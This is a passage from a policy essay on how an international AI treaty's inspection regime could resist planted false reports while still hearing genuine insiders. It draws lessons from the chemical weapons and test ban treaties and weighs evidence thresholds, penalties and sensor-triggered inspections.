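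A minority can prevail under both voting rules, but with opposite results. If 25 members of the chemical council call a request abusive and only ten defend it, the inspection still goes ahead because the objectors are six votes short. If 25 members of the test ban council support an inspection and only ten oppose it, the inspection fails because the supporters are five votes short.

ACRONYM Reports' *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the negotiators reached this rule. The United States wanted a rule like the chemical treaty's "red light", under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. It argued that evidence of an explosion could disappear while governments debated. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel, among others, feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on their military sites. They wanted a "green light" rule, under which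 an inspection would need approval from two thirds or three quarters of the Council.

Australia suggested that an inspection request based on evidence from the international monitoring network would go ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected, while one based only on a country's own intelligence would need two thirds in favour. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority of 26 votes for all requests. China refused to sign on those terms. After talks between Washington and Beijing in August 1996, the negotiators settled on 30 votes.

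The evidence rule would affect insiders most. A request must be based on the monitoring network or on technical information from a state's own means of verification, obtained in line with international law. Russia understood that last condition to exclude espionage. Under this wording, an insider's story could not support a request by itself. An accuser would therefore gain little by planting one, but a truthful engineer at a test site would also need seismograph or satellite data to support her account.

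An accuser could not flood a country with inspections either, because no state has to accept two at once. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider penalties. If it discovers the abuse only after the inspection is over, it has to rely on the treaty's general measures for dealing with violations.

None of the test ban treaty's safeguards has ever operated, because the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. In June 2026, Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), passed to carry out the treaty, still marked the treaty's text as "not in force". The test ban therefore shows which safeguards were acceptable to worried governments, but not whether those safeguards work.

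### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the chemical treaty took effect in 1997. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist writing in the same book as Asada, recalls predictions in 1992 of at least three or four requests a year in the treaty's early years.

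In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, former chief inspector Gade (2013) offers the most flattering explanation for the absence of challenge inspections, crediting "mutual confidence and trust" between the members. This is hard to believe. At a 2003 conference, the United States said that Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons and expressed concern about Sudan. It could have requested an inspection of either country but didn't. Syria later joined the treaty and kept using chlorine as a weapon.

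The threat of inspection may have deterred some governments from cheating, which would have left less to inspect, though nobody can measure how many violations it prevented. But deterrence can't explain why governments that thought they had found a violation still didn't request an inspection.

Some probably feared that the inspectors would find nothing. Asada suggests that the public might take an empty search as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for Washington to act alone against the suspect. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, had a similar worry about sending the OPCW to investigate attacks in Syria. She said that if it found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit it.

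Fear of retaliation may also deter requests. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of breaking the treaty. If Iran had requested an inspection in return, it could have been very awkward for Washington. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but the treaty gives no right to refuse, so using that power would have put the United States in breach.

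Greengarden thinks the Council would probably block a retaliatory request made without credible evidence. He may be too optimistic, because blocking it would take the same 31 votes that he considers hard to assemble against an American request. His suggestion that several governments make the first request together is better, because the target would find it harder to single one out for revenge.

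Worries about espionage discourage requests in two ways. An accuser has to support its charge, which may reveal how it collected its intelligence. In 2000, the United States said that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, but it never requested an inspection. Tucker thought Washington might have been protecting its sources. A government that fears foreign inspectors at home also has a reason not to make such inspections routine. India, for instance, compared them to entering someone else's house and objected to British proposals to use them regularly.

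The worry about exposing a spy doesn't explain Syria very well. People there had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks and their victims, which a government could have used to make a strong case.

Requesting a challenge inspection has probably become politically harder over time. A request amounts to a public accusation of cheating, and the first one would attract enormous attention. Tucker warned that the longer governments left the procedure unused, the more politically charged it would become and the more proof they would need. In 1989, Britain proposed a type of inspection that would not allege a violation, which might have avoided this problem. Developing countries thought it was too similar to a challenge inspection, and the proposal failed.

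Governments have also had alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain without one. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used Article IX's question procedure instead. Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

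In the latest example, The Washington Post, citing videos, documents and text messages, reported that Sudan's authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons. In March, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* had already called on Sudan to publish the findings of its own investigation into reported chemical attacks. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX and that the OPCW had offered technical help.

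These alternatives are easier on everyone but can be slow. In November 2016, the OPCW's Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a Syrian research centre. Syria received notice of the first one on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and let the inspectors in on 25 February. Syria had more than five weeks' warning, compared with about five days under the challenge procedure. Neither of the first two inspections found a violation, but the United States, Britain and France still bombed the centre in April 2018.

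The alternatives and the political repercussions probably explain most of the recent restraint. In the early years, when the OPCW had less experience with special missions, fear of failure and retaliation may have mattered more. Nobody has published the internal discussions that would settle this.

### Rules that nobody has tested

No government has abused the procedure, but the rules against abuse may not be the reason. Good rules would leave governments free to make serious requests, yet governments with serious evidence stayed away too. Something other than the abuse rules must have held them back, and it could also have held back dishonest accusers. Asada mentions the possible charge for costs only in a note, as something that might influence governments in general, and doubts that it explains American restraint.

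The Council has therefore never had to decide within 12 hours whether a real request was frivolous. It has also never reviewed a challenge inspection for abuse or made an accuser pay for one. Article IX doesn't define "frivolous" or "abusive", and no past decisions show how the Council would interpret them.

The OPCW does hold exercises, including one that simulated the whole process from the request to the final report. These exercises help train inspectors, but a diplomat in an exercise doesn't have to vote against a real ally. Practical arrangements were also incomplete in May 2025, when 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had still not named the airport or other point of entry that inspectors should use.

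A penalty can deter abuse even if it has never been applied. Some government may have dropped a dishonest request because it feared the review, but there is no public evidence of this.

### How much would repayment deter?

In the earlier model, planting a report is worthwhile when the expected value of the inspection exceeds the cost of the lie plus the expected penalty. The same condition applies to a government that openly makes an abusive request. Suppose an inspection is worth €100 million to that government and inventing the evidence costs €5 million. Under the chemical treaty's voting rule, a request would almost certainly lead to an inspection, so the accuser can expect to gain nearly €100 million.

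Even if the Council were certain to find abuse, the penalty would have to reach €95 million to make the request unprofitable. The OPCW's annual budget is €83 million (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Repayment alone could therefore deter this accuser only if a single inspection cost more than the OPCW plans to spend in a year.

A realistic bill would be far smaller. If the inspection cost €2 million, which is a guess, repayment would deter only accusers who valued it at less than €7 million. The Council might also fail to prove abuse:

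| Chance that the Council finds abuse | Penalty needed | Expected cost of a €2 million bill |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €95 million | €2 million |
| 50% | €190 million | €1 million |
| 10% | €950 million | €200,000 |

The €100 million value is invented. It might be much lower for a government that only wanted to annoy a rival, but it could easily be higher for a state that hoped to see inside a competitor's most advanced AI laboratory.

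The OPCW might also have trouble collecting a charge for an abusive request. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. A great power that leaves its ordinary dues unpaid could also ignore such a charge.

An official finding of abuse would probably hurt the requesting state more than the bill. For a state that values its reputation, the damage could be worth many times €2 million.

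The test ban's penalties are better designed, because a rich country can't simply pay them. A state that lost the right to request inspections could not keep using them to spy on a rival. It also could not request an inspection if it suspected a real violation, though another member could request one on its behalf.

Suspending an accuser from the Council would be harder under an AI treaty like MIRI's. In the paper version of that treaty, only the United States and China have seats at first. Suspending one of them for planting a report would leave its main rival to run the Council alone, and neither government is likely to accept a rule that could do that.

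### The sponsor who signs nothing

Article IX's duties and penalty apply to the state that requests the inspection. Suppose a hostile government sends someone posing as an engineer to a neutral country with a false story about a secret weapons plant. Officials there believe her and request an inspection in good faith, and the inspectors find nothing.

The Council would then ask whether the neutral country had abused its right. If it decided that the country was honest, nobody would pay. If it wrongly found abuse, the neutral country would pay for the sponsor's lie. Article IX doesn't penalise the sponsor in either case, so the sponsor need only consider the cost of the fabrication.

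Raising the penalty wouldn't solve this problem. It would make the neutral country more cautious about its sources, but might also lead it to turn away a truthful engineer.

The OPCW (2025) explains that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves, so a member state must always request one and has a reason to question the insider first.

MIRI's draft lets the Council act on its analysts' work alone, so there might be no requesting state to charge under a penalty copied from Article IX.

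## How could an AI treaty resist planted reports and still hear real insiders?

An AI treaty could let anyone report a violation but require more evidence for more intrusive inspection steps. A real engineer could then speak freely, while a rival state's plausible but unsupported story would lead only to a few questions and perhaps a short visit.

None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft penalises an abusive request for inspection. Scher and colleagues guarded against a different abuse. Article XII forbids states to use an attack on an AI project as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, and the Executive Council reviews every attack. Article XI lets a state complain that another has broken the treaty, but the only abuse it names is misuse of those attacks. A state facing a planted report could try to complain under Article XI, but it would struggle to say which rule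 the accuser had broken. Under the consensus rule, an accuser with a Council seat could also probably veto any finding against itself.

The table lists seven rules that might help. Nobody has tried them in an AI treaty, so the entries on motives and drawbacks are judgements.

| Rule | Motive it weakens | Main cost | In MIRI's draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence before intrusive access | Disruption, spying | Some true reports have no other evidence behind them | No, only "credible information" |
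| Questions and records first | Disruption | A cheat gets a warning | Optional |
| Inspectors report only the answer to the allegation | Spying | A bare answer convinces fewer people | Partly |
| A cap on inspections | Harassment | False reports can use up the quota | Yes, 20 a year |
| Quick public clearance | Scandal, an excuse to leave | Inspectors may clear a cheat too soon | No |
| Random routine visits | Drawing attention to the target | Honest states admit more inspectors | No, though declared sites get constant checks |
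| Penalties for deliberate lies | All of these, if someone finds the sponsor | Honest accusers may keep quiet | No |

### How much evidence each step should need

Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps for handling ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then look harder at the suspicious site or group. If they still had doubts, they could demand more detailed test results and eventually read the developer's code. In an extreme case, inspectors could have the state switch off its AI clusters during the investigation.

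Baker and colleagues don't say how sure inspectors should be before each step, but elementary decision theory gives a rough answer. Let p be the chance that the state is cheating, M the harm of missing a violation, and F the harm that the step does to an honest state. If the step is certain to reveal a violation, it is worth taking when

pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that M is 100. With invented values for F, the thresholds are:

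| Step | Harm to an honest state (F) | Chance of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question or request a record | 1 | 1% |
| Count the chips in one building | 10 | 9% |
| Read logs and repeat parts of a training run | 50 | 33% |
| Switch off a cluster | 300 | 75% |

The thresholds depend heavily on M. Someone who thinks one missed violation could end in human extinction might set M at 10,000, and then a 3% chance of cheating would justify switching off a cluster. Better procedures won't settle this disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The disagreement may also explain why drafters who fear extinction paid little attention to false alarms.

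Independent evidence, such as a chip seller's accounts or a satellite image, can move a case to the next step. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and show inspectors selected records on request. A company hiding a cluster would leave it out of these records, so the records would be more useful for clearing an honest company than for catching a careful violator.

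Asking for records also warns the target. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, a state has five days to answer a question, which is enough time to drive 125 servers away. To prevent this, inspectors could start with sources the target can't see them using and have someone watch the building before they ask anything. Watching the building first would require a change to the draft, which lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a site only after the Council has called an inspection.

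Scher suggests requiring warrants for the most intrusive searches, issued by an international judge whom the host country has helped to choose. The judge could hear about a secret source in private, and would have less motive than a rival government to believe or dismiss the source. But a state planning to cheat might accept only a judge who rarely granted warrants.

### Letting inspectors learn less

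A rival that wants secrets gains little from an inspection that yields only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues recommend that compliance tests give only that answer where possible, because even a few kilobytes of results could reveal an algorithm. But a yes or no convinces only people who trust the test, and it doesn't help inspectors decide what to do when the result looks odd.

Most tests this discreet haven't been developed yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready, so a treaty signed soon would send people to do checks that instruments might do under a later one. Spying during inspections would therefore yield the most in the treaty's first years. Negotiators could limit the damage by writing rules that give inspectors only the access they need to check a claim. To check a claim about 1,000 undeclared chips, for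 example, inspectors need to see every room and look inside the servers, but they don't need to log in to anything.

MIRI's draft allows the inspectorate to inform the public if its head thinks this may reduce the risk of extinction, but never requires it to announce that an accused state has been honest. Requiring that announcement within a few days would shorten the scandal and make a false allegation less useful to a government looking for an excuse to leave the treaty. The announcement should say which rooms the inspectors entered, when they entered them and how large a cluster they could have missed. If the allegation never became public, though, the announcement would reveal that someone had reported the building, and might help that person's employer find them. In that case the inspectorate should probably tell only the accused government.

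### Making visits ordinary

Random visits protect insiders and make planted reports less useful, but only if they extend beyond declared sites. The routine checks in MIRI's draft cover only declared sites, so inspectors at an unregistered warehouse would still attract attention. Scher and colleagues mention sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter in a country, because a smelter's power supply could hide a data centre. A treaty could extend this to a random sample of all buildings with large power connections. Their owners would object, with some justification, that they have nothing to do with AI.

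Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to people. They want developers to send relevant employees regularly to an office that the inspectors control. Each would spend the same amount of time there, so an employee who reported a violation would be away from her desk no longer than a colleague who had nothing to report. This would take little of a developer's time. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and if each spent half an hour with inspectors every three months, the interviews would take about 2,500 hours a year, or less than two inspectors' working time. The scheme would be impractical for a supplier such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

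The visits might also expose impostors. Baker and colleagues would check employees' identities against their publications and social media, and test whether they knew what their job required. These checks are meant to stop a developer from sending the wrong people, but they would also make it harder for an accuser to pass off an invented engineer as real. But a secret project would keep its staff off the list, so inspectors shouldn't reject a source just because she has never been to their office.

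A guilty state could exploit the cap on inspections by planting reports against itself early in the year, letting inspectors search twenty buildings with no violations, and refusing a twenty-first visit. The treaty could respond by applying the cap only to intrusive inspections and allowing many more short visits to count chips. Alternatively, it could keep the cap but let inspectors exceed it when they have independent evidence.

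### Punishing the sponsor and sparing the source

Any penalty should apply only to deliberate lies, or honest accusers would keep quiet, and it should fall on whoever sponsored the lie. An engineer who was tricked into making a false report has done nothing wrong, and even one who was paid to lie is more useful as a witness. A treaty could promise to keep protecting paid liars who admit the lie and name their recruiter, which would make every recruit a danger to the sponsor. None of the proposals above includes such an amnesty, and some people would surely invent a sponsor to qualify for it.

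Monetary rewards are easier to handle. Baker and colleagues suggest paying them only when inspectors can independently confirm a report, though people could still lie to get asylum.

### Could sensors replace accusers?

An AI treaty could let an unusual pattern of computing trigger an inspection by itself, so that no state would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed this in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies disarmament. They examined 99 compliance arrangements in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, and found that international organisations' inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check each other.

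Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate with three layers. The first is a global network that would monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that companies volunteer. In the second, inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a state's request, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. The third would trigger challenge inspections automatically, which they want because states have historically not requested such inspections when a great power protected the violator.

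The trigger would remove one reason to plant a report, since a persuasive witness would no longer be enough to get an inspection. But a rival could try to produce a persuasive signal instead. A country that exports chips could record a fake sale of 1,000 chips. Hackers could alter the readings from a power meter. A front company could also rent chips in the target's data centre and run a forbidden job on them. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²² FLOP, the size at which their draft begins to require approval, would cost about $5,600. Both the signal and the violation would then be real, although the target's government had nothing to do with them.

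Faking data is harder than writing an anonymous letter. Investigators can ask for the serial numbers of the chips in a recorded sale, or trace the payments for a rented cluster. They should compare at least two kinds of data from different owners before they act, because a rival would have to corrupt each one.

Honest errors are a bigger worry than forged signals. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume that an operator's chips run very efficiently, to stop a cheat from understating their efficiency. An honest operator with inefficient chips might then appear to have done more computing than it declared. The method can also miss a cheat who finds a way to do forbidden work while drawing the same power as the declared work would.

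A small error rate adds up when a network watches many sites. If it checks 2,000 sites every week and wrongly flags an honest one 0.1% of the time, it will raise about 104 false alarms a year. If five sites are cheating and it catches four of them, fewer than 4% of the alarms are real, which by the thresholds above justifies a question but not a visit. If a stricter setting cuts the false alarms to ten but catches only two of the five cheating sites, about one alarm in six is real, but three violators go undetected instead of one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also describes this balance as difficult, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the triggers to future work.

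The network would probably miss our engineer's cluster. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful to international inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, but not for clusters of 1,000. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful even for clusters of 16. The Uppsala article doesn't mention insiders, and a treaty that relied on its three layers alone would be weakest against small hidden clusters. Sensors would be better used to check insiders' reports than to replace them.

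### Would strict filters protect violators?

A serious objection to this caution is that, judging by the record on chemical weapons, an AI inspectorate should worry more about unreported violations than about too many accusations. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in Syria the government frightened medics into denying a real attack. Every extra requirement gives a violator more time and nervous governments another reason to do nothing. Scher, who ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, thinks they pose "little risk of co-option".

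He makes that remark while warning about repression and excessive surveillance, and he is probably right about those dangers. But a rival could still co-opt the channel from outside. The chemical treaty's record is a poor guide to how often that would happen, because a government had to sign every request, while MIRI's draft would accept anonymous reports from anyone. Volume can also be a problem for such channels. In one year, two people sent the American financial regulator about 12,000 tips.

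When inspectors are scarce, checking reports for independent evidence before choosing which sites to visit can catch more violators. Suppose an inspectorate receives 100 reports of hidden clusters, of which 20 are true, and can make 20 visits. If it chooses at random, it can expect to find four violators. If analysts first look for independent evidence, and find some for 60% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, they will be left with 12 true reports and eight false ones. Inspectors could then visit all 20 sites and find 12 violators.

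| | True reports | False reports | Chance that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence found | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| None found | 8 | 72 | 10% |

If inspectors spend their 20 visits on the reports in the first row, they find 12 violators instead of 4 and disturb 8 honest sites instead of 16.

The objection still applies to the eight true reports in the second row. If a treaty required independent evidence before any visit, inspectors couldn't act on these insiders' reports, including those about the best-hidden projects. Independent evidence should therefore determine which sites inspectors visit first and how much they may see, but a lack of it shouldn't close a case. Even the reports without support, at 10%, are just above the 9% threshold for counting chips.

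Visiting all of them would take more inspectors, but they wouldn't necessarily be expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine-learning engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire many people who can review training code, but it could train ordinary technicians to recognise and count AI chips.

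### The same report, false and true

Suppose the inspectorate receives an anonymous message saying that a named warehouse contains 1,000 undeclared AI chips. In the false version, a rival's intelligence service wrote the message, and the warehouse holds ordinary servers belonging to the target's intelligence agency. In the true version, our engineer wrote it, and a forbidden training run began on the chips that morning. Analysts put the chance of a violation at 20% in both versions because the message is the same.

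Under the majority rule in MIRI's web version, the Council could vote on the first day and inspectors could enter on the second. A staged system might allow three days for quiet checks and one for a vote, while satellites monitored the warehouse. Inspectors would enter on the fifth day and would be allowed only to count chips. If they found any, they could ask for the logs.

| | MIRI's web version | Staged system |
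|---|---|---|
| False report | Inspectors find no AI chips but may see the agency's secrets. Nobody has to announce the result | Inspectors find no AI chips, touch no computers and publish the result if the charge has leaked |
| True report | Inspectors find the chips with the run about 17% complete | Inspectors find the chips with the run about 43% complete |

The percentages are based on a run that takes 11.7 days to reach the draft's ceiling, which is Scher and colleagues' estimate for 1,000 H100s. The draft's system is clearly faster, but with 10,000 chips the run would take little more than a day, and both systems would be too late to stop it. The quiet checks therefore need a strict time limit, and a shorter one when a report describes a larger cluster.

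The staged system does better when the report is false. The rival causes a visit but learns almost nothing from it, and the target can cite a published result if the story reaches a newspaper. The defence is incomplete, because a few foreigners have still walked through an intelligence agency's server room and the inspectorate will probably never learn who wrote the message.

The quiet checks can also mislead. If the chips in the true version were smuggled, the analysts might find no record of a sale and lower their estimate from 20% to 10%. A rule that required independent evidence would end the case there and let the run finish. The staged system would still send people to count the chips, but a 10% estimate would barely justify the visit. If the estimated harm to honest states were slightly higher, no one would be sent.

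If the warehouse were in China or the United States, that country's government could veto the inspection under the consensus rule in the paper's version. Nobody could then clear up the suspicion raised by a rival's false report, and a real engineer who had risked prison to send a true one would not get the warehouse inspected.
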